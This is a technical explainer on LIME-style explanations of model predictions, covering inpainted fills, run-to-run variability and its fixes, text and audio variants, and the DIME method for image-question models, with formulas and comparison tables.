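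Inpainting is an alternative in which a neural network generates content that matches the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen added it to LIME in 2020 in a method called LIME-G, which used the inpainting network DeepFill. According to Lindl and colleagues, LIME-G performed about as well as LIME on the saliency metric, a measure of explanation quality.

Lindl and colleagues' own method, LILI, uses a newer network, LaMa, which is fast enough to fill in the 1,000 pictures that LIME typically needs. But Quickshift tends to leave traces of an object along its border, and LaMa is good enough to redraw the rose hips that LIME was supposed to hide from such traces. LILI therefore widens each hidden region by a few pixels. In one example, the classifier's confidence stayed high without this margin but dropped sharply with a margin of eight pixels.

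Lindl and colleagues compared the three methods on Inception V3. For the saliency score, the table shows the best of the four margins they tried with LIME-G and LILI.

| Method | Realism (FID, lower is better) | Saliency score (lower is better) | Agreement between runs (Kendall's W) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, mean colour | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.74 | 0.723 | 8.7–9.2 |
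| LILI | 6.7 | −1.82 | 0.852 | 12.1–12.6 |

The realism measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the features that Inception V3 computes for 10,000 real photographs with those for 50,000 masked copies of them. By this measure, LILI's pictures are by far the closest to real ones, and LIME-G's are further away than pictures with flat patches. But FID doesn't measure whether the object has gone, so a fill that redrew every hidden object perfectly would get an excellent score while hiding nothing.

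The saliency score tests whether the highlighted area is enough for the network to recognise the class. It crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the most important regions, enlarges the crop and submits it to the network:

score = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the crop's share of the picture's area and p is the probability of the class, so a small crop with a high probability gets a low score. LILI's lead of 0.19 over LIME equals a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. This lead is small compared with the differences between pictures, since the middle half of LIME's 100 scores spans 1.1. LILI's figure is also the best of four settings, and with a margin of eight pixels it scored −1.69, slightly worse than LIME-G's best score. The result is modest evidence that generated fills help locate the right area, but it doesn't test the size of the coefficients.

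For the repeatability test, Lindl and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of 100 pictures, keeping the segmentation fixed and widening the regions by five pixels for LIME-G and LILI. They then compared the rankings of the ten most important superpixels. If m runs rank n superpixels, Kendall's W is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S measures how much the superpixels' rank totals differ. To calculate it, one adds up each superpixel's ranks over all the runs, subtracts the average total, squares the differences and sums them. W is 1 if every run gives the same order and 0 if all the totals are equal. For ten runs without ties, the average Spearman correlation between two runs is (10W − 1)/9, which comes to 0.88 for LIME, 0.84 for LILI and 0.69 for LIME-G.

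Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower agreement with inpainting. First, an inpainted superpixel looks different depending on what else the mask hides, whereas one filled with its mean colour always looks the same. Second, the widened regions overlap their neighbours, so hiding one superpixel alters part of the next. Both effects add variation that a linear surrogate can't represent. The first effect can be useful, however, because an object that spans two superpixels may disappear only when the mask hides both.

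The most repeatable explanation is therefore not necessarily the most faithful. In the plaster example, running default LIME with more masks would make the ranking more consistent, but the plaster still wouldn't come first.

A generated fill also makes the explanation depend on the inpainting model. With LILI, the coefficient for the frog's hands would estimate how much they add to the prediction compared with whatever LaMa generates in their place. LaMa was trained on pictures of places and celebrity faces, so it may be poor at predicting what belongs there.

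### Why repeated runs differ

A region's coefficient is roughly the average score with the region kept minus the average with it hidden. With 1,000 masks, each average covers about 500 pictures, which also differ in which other regions are hidden. The effects of those differences cancel out only approximately, and the remaining error varies from run to run.

If the surrogate's estimates are typically off by s and LIME draws n masks, the standard error of a coefficient is about 2s/√n. For s = 0.2 and 1,000 masks, this is 0.013. Two superpixels with true coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04 would then be ranked in the wrong order in about 29% of runs. With 4,000 masks this would fall to 13%, and reducing it to below 5% would take nearly 9,000. A superpixel with a coefficient of 0.60 would rank first at all of these sample sizes.

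Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, studied this variation in text and tables by running LIME 100 times on the same input. One experiment used artificial data divided into six groups, each with its own known relevant features. In three groups, LIME mostly chose features that separated the groups from one another instead of those that mattered within the group. Sampling closer to the input recovered the right features in the one group where they tried it. Drawing more samples from the original, wider range would only have made LIME choose the wrong features more consistently.

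S-LIME decides how many samples to draw. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, first show the problem on a table of breast cancer data, where only three features appeared consistently in LIME's top five over 100 runs. Their method applies to the Lasso version of LIME, which adds features one at a time. At each step, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and estimates p, the chance that a new sample of the same size would reverse their order. If p is above a chosen limit α, it increases the sample from n to

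n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

where Z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Suppose 1,000 masks give p = 0.20 and the limit is 0.05. The formula then asks for about 3,800 masks. For two nearly equal candidates with p = 0.45, it would ask for about 171,000. Zhou and colleagues therefore allow a maximum sample size. In such a case, it is more informative to report a tie than to keep sampling until one region comes out ahead.

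*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) adds outside information instead of more samples. It uses Bayesian regression to combine the coefficients estimated from the masks with prior expectations, for example from another explanation method. Zhao and colleagues report explanations that are more consistent and less sensitive to the kernel. The prior expectations don't change from run to run, so they make the explanations more consistent even if they are wrong. A strong enough prior would give the same explanation every time, even for a different network.

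GLIME changes the sampling itself. In an example from Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, two runs of LIME with 16,384 masks had an overlap below 0.4, where 1 means identical lists of regions. For lists of five, that would be at most two regions in common. Tan and colleagues blame the proximity weights. They give a mask that hides h superpixels the weight

e^(−h/σ²)

with σ = 0.25. Hiding one superpixel reduces the weight to about one ten-millionth, and hiding ten reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost none of the masks then affect the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero.

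GLIME instead draws more of the masks that would have had large weights. It keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) rather than 1/2, and then counts all masks equally. With unlimited masks it gives the same explanation as the weighted procedure, but it gets there with fewer. At σ = 1, it keeps each superpixel with probability 0.73. With 20 superpixels and the same σ, 1,000 weighted coin-toss masks carry only about as much information as 21 equally weighted ones. At σ = 0.25, however, the probability rises to 0.9999999. Nearly every sample would then be the original photograph, so GLIME can't make such a narrow kernel practical with this kind of mask.

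The problem is also much smaller in the standard LIME software, which uses cosine distance and so gives most masks similar weights. For a picture with 60 superpixels, 1,000 masks provide about as much information as 950 equally weighted ones. GLIME's sampling therefore has little to correct, and most of the variation is ordinary sampling error.

Knab and colleagues later ran LIME and all three variants with each of their five segmentations. On ResNet-101, GLIME reduced the standard deviation of the coefficients by 11% to 17%, about the reduction expected from drawing 25% to 45% more masks. On the other three networks, it made no difference or slightly increased the variation. The standard deviations for S-LIME and BayLIME were always within 0.001 of LIME's. But the comparison used 256 masks per explanation and gave BayLIME no prior information, so it was unlikely to reveal either variant's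 main advantage.

### What to report beside the picture

A highlighted photograph shows none of these choices, so the caption or the text should state them. For the frog, the entries might look like this, with invented results:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | Quickshift, default settings, 60 superpixels |
| Fill | Mean colour of each superpixel |
| Masks | 1,000 coin tosses, cosine distance, kernel width 0.25 |
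| Repeated runs | 10 random seeds; face in the top five in all 10 runs, left hand in 6 |
| Coefficients, mean and standard deviation | Face 0.60 ± 0.01; left hand 0.04 ± 0.01 |

Fixing the random seed lets someone else reproduce the picture, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error. When comparing runs, a rank correlation over all 60 superpixels may be low only because dozens of unimportant ones change places, while the overlap of the top five ignores their order and the size of their coefficients. Reporting the mean and standard deviation of the coefficient for each highlighted region avoids both problems.

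Repeated runs with the same settings show only the effect of chance. To check the effects of segmentation and fill, the user has to run LIME again with different choices for them. If the frog's hands are among the top five segments when the fill is the mean colour, but not when it is black or an inpainted background, the user should say in the caption that the result depends on the fill.

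## How does the same method explain predictions on text and sound?

LIME works on any kind of input that a user can divide into parts and alter. For each new modality, the user has to choose four things:

- units that a person can understand, such as words
- a way to hide a unit
- a distance between the original input and a masked copy
- a target score

The rest of the procedure stays the same. Two of the four choices usually carry over from images. The target score is the probability of a class, and the software measures distance between masks. Most of the work is therefore in choosing the units and how to hide them.

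### Deleting words

For text, the units are words, and LIME hides a word by deleting it, so it needs no fill. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the software's default procedure, which treats each distinct word as one unit. If "good" appears ten times, LIME deletes all ten at once. A word used in two senses, such as "bank", gets a single coefficient for both.

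The software also draws its masks differently for text. Following the 2016 paper, it first picks how many words to delete, with every number equally likely, instead of tossing a coin for each word. In a review with 35 distinct words, about one mask in seven deletes five words or fewer, compared with about one in 89,000 with coin tosses. Text explanations therefore use many more nearly complete inputs than image explanations do. The default number of masks is also five times as large, at 5,000.

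The proximity weights therefore matter more. They range from 0.98 for a text that has lost a tenth of its words to 0.02 for one that has lost nine tenths. In one example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a kernel width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width.

### The newsgroup classifier

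The classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes. It received only the words in each post, without their order. Ribeiro and colleagues explained its prediction for one post and found that the prediction relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

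They then looked for "Posting" in the training data. It appeared in 22% of the posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If the two classes were the same size, predicting "atheism" whenever the word appeared and "Christianity" otherwise would be right for about 72% of the posts. The held-out posts had the same pattern, which helps explain the 94% accuracy.

LIME showed only that the word "Posting" affected this prediction. A reader had to recognize that the word is irrelevant to religion, and someone had to count the training posts to find out why the classifier used it. Deleting the headers would not have been enough, because without them the classifier used the names of people who posted often. When Ribeiro and colleagues trained a version without many of these words, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on held-out posts but rose from 57.3% to 69.0% on web pages. They also had crowd workers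 use LIME's explanations to choose between the two classifiers and to remove misleading words.

### What deletion does to meaning

Deleting words suits both this classifier and the review classifiers because they ignore word order. A model that reads words in order may respond to the ungrammatical sentence that deletion leaves, as well as to the missing word. Deletion can also reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving it grammatical, as when "not" is removed from "the food was not good".

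Suppose a model gives a longer review containing "not good" a 0.1 probability of being positive. The probability rises to 0.9 if only "not" is missing, and to 0.5 whenever "good" is missing. Keeping "good" lowers the probability by 0.4 if "not" is present and raises it by 0.4 if "not" is missing. If LIME weights these cases equally, the two effects cancel and "good" gets a coefficient of about zero, while "not" gets about −0.4. A reader might conclude that the model ignores "good", although it responds strongly to the word in either context.

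*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) still describes word deletion as the usual form of LIME for text. It says the method is popular because it is faster than exact SHAP, another explanation method, and works with any model.

### Results that hold for simple text models

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients approach a limit for text too, and worked out what it is for some simple models.

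One of their examples is a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. For a long review and equal weights, their formulas give "food" a coefficient of about 0.7, the other two words about 0.2 each, and every irrelevant word close to zero. This ranking is sensible because "food" alone is enough for the model to return 1. They also ran LIME 100 times with its default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, and the coefficients matched the theory.

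The same formulas show how the sampling helps with phrases. If a model returns 1 only when p particular words are all present, each of them gets a coefficient of about

6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

in a long text with equal weights. For five words this is 0.14, compared with 0.06 for a shape that spans five superpixels under coin tosses. Masks that keep all five units are more common when LIME often deletes only a few words.

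They also analysed linear models that use TF-IDF, which gives a word a larger value when it is frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. If the model multiplies the word's value φ by a weight λ, LIME's coefficient is roughly 1.36 · λ · φ. The factor exceeds 1 because TF-IDF rescales each document's values to a fixed overall length, so when LIME deletes some words, the values of the others rise. The coefficients still rank the words correctly, but subtracting a word's coefficient from the model's score would overstate the effect of deleting only that word.

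These proofs cover models that ignore word order. They don't show that LIME is accurate for a language model that reads whole sentences.

### Stretches of time and frequency

Many sound classifiers receive a spectrogram, a grid showing a recording's energy at each moment in each frequency band. It looks like a picture, but its regions are harder to interpret. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, 2017) introduced SoundLIME, whose units are stretches of time, bands of frequency, or blocks limited in both.

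LIME has been applied to models that detect singing. A decision tree was right on 71.4% of the test excerpts and a random forest on 76.3%, while always answering "singing" would have scored 57.5%. One-second excerpts were divided into ten segments, numbered 0 to 9, to see what the models relied on. Two of the excerpts had singing in only part of the second.

| Segments with singing | Decision tree's top three | Random forest's top three |
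|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 6, 5, 3 | 0, 2, 6 |
| 6 to 9 | 0, 4, 6 | 6, 9, 8 |

In each case, only one of the tree's top three segments contained singing, about as many as a random choice would give. In other excerpts, most of the tree's top segments contained the strong onset of an instrument, so Mishra and colleagues suspected that the tree was responding to instruments instead of voices. Two excerpts from one song are not enough to confirm this.

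They also used 24 blocks of time and frequency to explain a neural network's predictions, and compared the top three blocks with a gradient-based map. Across 1,349 excerpts, these three blocks contained an average of 46.5% of the points the map highlighted. Three random blocks would contain about 12.5%. The agreement ranged from under 10% to 100%.

Hiding a stretch of sound means filling it with other values, and silence is hard to define. SoundLIME originally used zeros, but in a spectrogram on a logarithmic scale, zero may be louder than the quiet passages. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) compared different fills on 656 artificial excerpts, each with singing in exactly three of its ten segments. The table shows how often SoundLIME's three top-ranked segments matched the three with singing.

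| Fill | All three correct | At least two correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the excerpt | about 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Random noise | 18% | 80% |
| Minimum of the excerpt | 7% | 63% |

A random choice would get all three right less than 1% of the time, so every fill did better than chance. But the test assumes that the network relies on the segments that contain singing to detect it. The network was also trained on voices with accompaniment, while these segments contained only voices.

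The explanations became fairly stable only at about 50,000 samples. Ten segments allow 1,024 different masks, so scoring each mask once would have taken about 2% as many queries and removed the random variation.

### Voices and instruments as units

Sounds add together, whereas objects in a photograph usually hide what is behind them. A singer and a guitar can occupy the same block of a spectrogram, and a single note has energy at several separate frequencies. A block may therefore contain parts of several instruments' sounds without containing all of any one instrument's sound.

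*audioLIME* (2020) uses instruments as units. A source-separation model splits the recording into tracks such as vocals, drums and bass, and LIME hides a track by leaving it out of the mix. Every masked input is therefore playable music, and a user can listen to the tracks that LIME selects. SoundLIME's blocks can also be turned back into sound, but the listener hears a short fragment of the mix.

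Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, tested audioLIME on deliberately flawed classifiers. They trained networks to distinguish guitar from piano, using mixes in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. In one version, accuracy was 99.9% on test mixes with the same pattern and 12.6% when the drums accompanied the piano instead. When the networks mistook these piano mixes for guitar, audioLIME ranked drums first in over 99% of cases, both with several separation models and with the original instrument tracks.

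They could score every possible mask, between 16 and 64 per excerpt, because there were so few tracks. Repeated runs therefore gave the same results. They also explained the predictions of untrained networks, and no instrument consistently ranked first. If drums had ranked first there too, the explanations would have reflected the recordings rather than what the networks had learned.

Haunschmid and colleagues explained an existing music tagger's predictions for 478 three-second snippets from six songs tagged hip-hop and found that vocals contributed most. They point out that this doesn't mean any singing would produce the tag. The explanation doesn't show whether the voice's rhythm, tone or words matter.

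### When the cause is small

Drums that decide nearly every prediction are easy for LIME to find. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) tested it on subtler causes. They reversed a singing detector's answer by making tiny changes to recordings, then checked whether LIME located those changes. The spectrogram had 20 blocks, and LIME used 8,192 masks.

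LIME found visible shapes drawn on the spectrogram, but it ranked a single, imperceptibly altered block first in fewer than half of the excerpts. This is well above the 5% expected by chance, but the explanations would still mislead a user more often than not. The surrogate's R² was only slightly higher for correct explanations than for wrong ones, so it was little help in identifying the wrong ones.

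Part of the failure comes from what LIME measures. It estimates what happens when a whole block is replaced with its fill, and by that measure another block may matter more than the altered one. But the altered block explains why the answer differs from the one for the original recording, and someone trying to find out why the detector made a mistake would want to find that block.

### Sound and lyrics together

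*MusicLIME* (Sotirou, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to models that receive both a recording and its lyrics. It divides the recording into ten time segments and separates each into vocals, drums, bass and other instruments, which gives 40 sound units. Each distinct word in the lyrics is also a unit. A single mask covers both the sound units and the words, so one surrogate gives every unit a coefficient on the same scale.

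The model combined a language network with an audio network to predict a song's genre or emotion, with nine options for each. It was trained on about 50,000 songs.

| Input | Genre accuracy | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics only | 45.1% | 32.3% |
| Sound only | 53.8% | 48.3% |
| Both | 57.3% | 48.5% |

To describe whole genres, Sotirou and colleagues averaged the absolute coefficients over 128 songs, with 5,000 masks per song. The top ten units were mostly words for hip hop, mostly sound for punk, and a mixture for pop. For emotions, sound units dominated, which fits the small gain in accuracy from adding lyrics.

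The average for each unit includes only the songs where its coefficient isn't zero, so a word that appears in one song with a coefficient of 0.2 ranks above a drum unit that averages 0.15 across all 128. Because the average uses absolute values, a word that lowers the hip hop score counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

Sotirou and colleagues find it reassuring that the results fit what people know about each genre, but had not yet evaluated the explanations with users. MusicLIME's surrogate is linear, so it can't show that a lyric matters only when a particular sound accompanies it, although they describe the method as revealing how sound and lyrics interact.

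| Modality | Unit | Fill | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Superpixel | Grey, mean colour or generated content | Fill may leave traces of the object or add new shapes |
| Text | Distinct word | None; LIME deletes the word | Deletion can break grammar or reverse the meaning |
| Sound (SoundLIME) | Stretch of time, frequency or both | Zero, mean, minimum or noise | One unit may mix several instruments |
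| Sound (audioLIME) | Separated voice or instrument | None; LIME leaves the track out | Doesn't show which property of the track matters |
| Sound and lyrics (MusicLIME) | Instrument in a stretch of time; distinct word | None; LIME leaves out the track or word | No term for interactions between sound and words |

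## How is a prediction explained when the model reads an image and text together?

A model that answers questions about pictures should respond to the same object differently depending on the question. Separate lists of important patches and words can't show how the response to one depends on the other. A method called DIME splits the model's score into two parts: what the picture and the text each contribute by themselves, and what depends on the two together. It then runs LIME on each part.

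### The score of an answer

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question and returns an answer. LXMERT, one of the models in the DIME experiments, does this by classification. According to *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020), there are about 3,100 possible answers for VQA 2.0, a collection of questions about real photographs. Each answer has a logit, so the target score can be the logit of "glass", just as it could be the logit of "tree frog" for Inception.

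LXMERT gets its visual input from an object detector, which finds 36 boxes in the photograph and describes each with a list of numbers. LIME can still hide superpixels, but the detector then has to process every masked picture, and a patch of uniform color may change which boxes it finds.

CLIP, another widely used model, scores how well a picture matches a sentence. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers v, called an embedding, and another turns the sentence into an embedding t of the same length. The score is their cosine similarity, which Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, write as

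score = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

CLIP has no list of answers, so to use it for questions, *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) attaches a candidate answer to the question and uses the match between the picture and this combined text as the score to be explained. Because the score reflects the whole text, a table in the picture may raise it by matching the word "table" in the question, whatever the answer. Subtracting the score for another answer to the same question would remove much of this effect.

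A model that writes free-text answers does not choose from a fixed list of answers or produce a single score for how well the image and text match. If the model provides the probability of a given wording, LIME can use the probability of one fixed answer as the score to explain.

### One input at a time

The simplest approach is to run LIME twice, once masking parts of the image while keeping the question fixed, and once deleting words from the question while keeping the image fixed.

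*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) shows the weakness of this approach with a photograph that contains a glass table, a glass bottle and a wine glass. Asked "What is the table made of?", LXMERT answers "glass". LIME highlights parts of the table and the bottle, but the highlighting doesn't show why they raise the score for that answer. The bottle may raise it because any glass in a picture makes "glass" a more likely answer. The table may raise it for the same reason, or because the question asks about the table.

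Running LIME on the question as well doesn't show whether the model uses the image and the question separately or in combination. For example, two invented models could score "glass" based only on whether the table is visible and whether the question contains the word "table". Model A adds 2 for each. Model B starts at 2 and adds another 2 only if both are present.

| Table in the picture | Word "table" | Model A | Model B |
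|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Kept | 4 | 4 |
| Hidden | Kept | 2 | 2 |
| Visible | Deleted | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden | Deleted | 0 | 2 |

Hiding the table while keeping the word lowers either model's score by 2 points, and so does deleting the word while keeping the table. LIME therefore gives the same two explanations for both models, although only model B connects the word with the object. The models differ only when both the table and the word are missing, and neither run produces that input.

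Explaining the image and the text in separate runs can also miss both causes, just as hiding one frog at a time can miss both frogs. If a model gives a score of 4 whenever the table or the word is present, hiding only one of them leaves the score at 4, so both get a coefficient of zero.

Masking the picture and the question together, as MusicLIME does with sound and lyrics, would produce the missing input. But with equal weights, a linear surrogate would still give the table and the word a coefficient of 1 each in model B, as if each had a separate effect.

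### Unimodal contributions and interaction

DIME, short for "disentangled multimodal explanations", writes the model's score for a picture x₁ and a text x₂ as

M(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₁₂(x₁, x₂)

The unimodal contributions g₁ and g₂ depend only on the image and only on the text, respectively. The interaction g₁₂ depends on both.

On its own, this equation allows many splits, including one that sets g₁ and g₂ to zero and counts the whole score as interaction. Lyu and colleagues rule this out by requiring the interaction to average to zero over all pictures for every text, and over all texts for every picture. If a photograph raises the "glass" score by the same amount whatever the question, that amount doesn't average to zero over the questions, so it has to go into g₁.

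The formula for the split follows from the condition. Averaging the score over all pictures removes the interaction and leaves g₂(x₂) plus a constant. Averaging over all texts leaves g₁(x₁) plus another constant. Adding the two averages and subtracting the overall average removes both constants:

unimodal part = average over pictures + average over texts − overall average

interaction = score − unimodal part

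The condition fixes the interaction and the sum g₁ + g₂, but not g₁ and g₂ individually, because adding 1 to g₁ and subtracting 1 from g₂ leaves the sum unchanged. This doesn't matter for LIME, since a constant changes only the surrogate's intercept.

The calculation comes from EMAP, a method by Hessel and Lee. It takes N picture-text pairs from a dataset, uses the model to score every picture with every text, and averages the results. Hessel and Lee proved that, over these N² combinations, no other sum of a picture term and a text term comes closer to the model's scores in squared error. EMAP tests whether interactions improve a model's accuracy on a dataset, whereas DIME uses the split to explain one prediction. *MultiViz* (2022) also includes EMAP and adds a gradient test for interactions. If the score is a plain sum, a slight change to the picture has the same effect whatever the text,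 so the mixed second derivative with respect to picture and text is zero.

An invented example with two pictures and two questions shows the arithmetic. The scores are for the answer "glass".

| | "What is the table made of?" | "What colour is the wall?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass table | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wooden table | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 2 |

For the glass table with the table question, the unimodal part is 3 + 2.5 − 2 = 3.5 and the interaction is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. The same calculation gives an interaction of −0.5 for the glass table with the wall question, so the interaction averages zero over the two questions, as required.

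The sampling formulas in the DIME paper add up the scores without dividing by N, which would give a unimodal part of 6 + 5 − 8 = 3 here. The algorithm in the paper's appendix averages the scores, so the error seems to be only in the printed formulas.

DIME measures each effect against the average, so a unimodal contribution is an average effect that need not occur with every text. Replacing the wooden table with the glass one raises the score by 2 for the table question and by 0 for the wall question, an average of 1. DIME counts this average rise as unimodal, which is why the interaction is only 0.5 even though the picture affects the score only when the question is about the table.

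### Four explanations instead of two

DIME separates what the image and text each contribute on their own (the unimodal part) from what their interaction contributes. It runs LIME twice on each part, masking the image in one run and the text in the other, which gives four explanations.

They have a simple relation to ordinary LIME. Because LIME's coefficients add up when scores do, the unimodal explanation of the picture is, with a large sample and the same masks throughout, approximately the average of the ordinary LIME explanations for all the sampled questions. The interaction explanation is the ordinary explanation for the actual question minus that average. In the photograph with the table and the bottle, the coefficients might look like this:

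| Object | Ordinary LIME, table question | Unimodal (average over questions) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Bottle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but they match the pattern that Lyu and colleagues report for LXMERT. The unimodal explanation highlights the bottle, the wine glass and the table, while the interaction explanation highlights only the table.

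The interaction explanation shows that this question makes the table matter more than it usually does. It does not support their conclusion that one can be certain LXMERT answered "glass" because of the table and not the bottle, since the answer depends on the whole score and not just on the interaction. In the invented example, hiding the bottle would still lower the score by 0.6.

Negative interaction coefficients are also easy to misread. If the bottle added 0.2 to the score for "glass" for this question, compared with 0.6 on average, its interaction coefficient would be −0.4. DIME's display would mark the bottle in red, as evidence against "glass", although hiding it would lower the score.

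### The cost of the averages

DIME needs averages over pictures and texts for every mask. With N sampled picture-text pairs and S masks, recalculating all N² combinations for each mask would take S · N² queries. For 100 pairs and 1,000 masks, that is 10 million queries for the picture alone.

Lyu and colleagues avoid most of this computation by storing the N² scores in a table. Masking a picture changes only its own row, so each mask needs N new scores, one for every sampled question. In the same example, filling the table takes 10,000 queries, and DIME can reuse it to explain any of the 100 pairs. Each explanation takes another 100,000 queries each for the masked pictures and the masked questions, compared with 2,000 in total for running ordinary LIME on both. Qin and colleagues, who compared DIME with their own less computationally demanding method, counted about 264,000 queries per DIME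 explanation for LXMERT.

CLIP allows a much cheaper calculation, because it encodes pictures and texts separately. DIME could encode each masked picture once and compare it with the stored embeddings of all the texts, which takes almost no time. The interaction itself also becomes simple. If v and t are scaled to length 1, and v̄ and t̄ are their averages over the sample, then

interaction = (v − v̄) · (t − t̄)

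The interaction is thus the match between what distinguishes this picture from the average picture and what distinguishes this text from the average text.

### Tests of the split

Lyu and colleagues first tested DIME on artificial data for which they knew the true contributions. Each input consisted of two lists of ten random numbers, one for each modality. The label depended on whether a total was positive. This total was the sum of all 20 numbers plus the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists, so the individual numbers made up the unimodal contribution and the products made up the interaction between modalities. They trained a small network to 97.3% accuracy on this task and explained its predictions for 1,000 test inputs. The table shows the average correlation between each explanation and the true contributions.

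| Explanation | Correlation with the list's own numbers | Correlation with the products |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LIME, list 1 | 0.700 | 0.627 |
| DIME unimodal, list 1 | 0.982 | −0.001 |
| DIME interaction, list 1 | 0.027 | 0.960 |
| Plain LIME, list 2 | 0.675 | 0.654 |
| DIME unimodal, list 2 | 0.979 | −0.003 |
| DIME interaction, list 2 | −0.003 | 0.947 |

DIME separates the two kinds of contribution almost perfectly in this test, where the two inputs are independent and the interaction is simple. Plain LIME mixes the two, so it correlates only moderately with each, but that doesn't make its coefficients wrong. If hiding a number sets it to zero, the score loses both the number and its product with the other list. Even a perfect explanation of the total effect would therefore have a correlation of about 0.71 with each part, close to what LIME achieved.

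For real models, they swapped the question, kept the picture and the explained answer the same, and checked how much the explanation of the picture changed. They used 100 items from VQA 2.0 and 100 from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes with questions about their properties, positions and number. The table gives the average cosine distance between the coefficients before and after the swap, which is 0 if the coefficients keep the same proportions and 1 if they are unrelated.

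| Dataset and model | Unimodal explanation | Interaction explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, MDETR | 0.005 | 0.295 |
| VQA 2.0, LXMERT | 0.001 | 0.808 |

The unimodal explanation averages over the same sampled questions whichever one the user asks, so its distances are almost bound to be near zero. They confirm that the calculation works as designed, but not that the explanation is faithful. The interaction distances are more informative because they suggest that both models use different parts of the picture for different questions. Lyu and colleagues don't report the distance between two runs with the same question, which would be a useful baseline.

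Interactions also had larger coefficients than unimodal contributions on CLEVR, as expected for a dataset that requires the model to combine picture and question. Over 100 items, the five largest interaction coefficients for the picture averaged 1.63 in absolute value, more than four times the unimodal average. For the question, the interaction average was 3.81, and the unimodal average was about 60% of that. The question alone still helps because its wording often indicates whether the answer should be a number, a property, or yes or no.

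### What people made of the explanations

Five people with some background in machine learning judged whether each of 52 LXMERT predictions on VQA 2.0 came mainly from the text, the image or the interaction between them, or from both unimodal contributions and interaction. They answered once with plain LIME explanations and again after seeing DIME's.

| | Plain LIME | DIME |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.23 | 3.77 |
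| Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.18 | 0.57 |

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so DIME's explanations made the judgements much more consistent. But the right answers were unknown, so higher agreement doesn't show that the judgements were more accurate. The annotators also always saw DIME's explanations second, after they had already thought about the item. Some of the gain may also come from the format, because DIME presents unimodal contributions and interaction separately, and these were the categories the annotators had to choose between.

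Another exercise sorted LXMERT's answers by whether the interaction explanation picked out the right part of the picture. The three categories contain 138 items in the published counts, but the stated total is 118, so the counts can't support any claim about how often LXMERT finds the right region.

The individual cases are still useful as examples. In one, the interaction explanation highlighted a baseball bat, but the words of the question pushed LXMERT towards "glove". In another, about the colour of a fire hydrant, the red part of the hydrant had a negative interaction coefficient for "silver and red". Lyu and colleagues infer that LXMERT didn't treat the red part as belonging to the hydrant. Like the comparison between frog hands and billiard balls, this reading is plausible but would need a separate test, such as painting the red part silver.

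### Where the method stops working

DIME needs a score that can change by small amounts. Lyu and colleagues tried it on a model that returns only its chosen answer, scoring that answer 1 and every other answer −1. The masks often didn't change the answer, so the score stayed the same and LIME had no variation to fit.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of modalities. With three, such as video, sound and text, a sample of N examples would require N³ combinations, or a million for a sample of 100. The interaction would also split into three pairwise parts and one that depends on all three inputs, and each part would need its own explanation.

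The result also depends on which data the user samples. If three of every four questions in the earlier two-question example had been about the wall, the interaction for the glass table and the table question would have been 0.75 instead of 0.5, even with the same model scores. The averages also include combinations that nobody would submit, such as "What is the table made of?" with a photograph of a beach, so LXMERT's scores for these mismatched pairs affect what DIME counts as unimodal.

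DIME doesn't connect individual words with individual image patches. It may mark both the patch showing a table and the word "table" as important, but a user has to guess that the two belong together.

### Do separate explanations mislead?

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that researchers should stop explaining each modality separately. One example is a system that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. A heatmap highlights hazy areas of the lungs, and a separate explanation highlights the word "cough". Both look reasonable to a doctor, but the system may have ignored the X-ray and relied entirely on the word.

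LIME's coefficients could reveal whether the system ignored the X-ray. If it did, hiding parts of the image would not change the score, so every patch would have a coefficient near zero. The usual display of the top five patches doesn't show this, but printing the coefficients would, without a multimodal method. Printing them would not distinguish models A and B, whose coefficients are identical.

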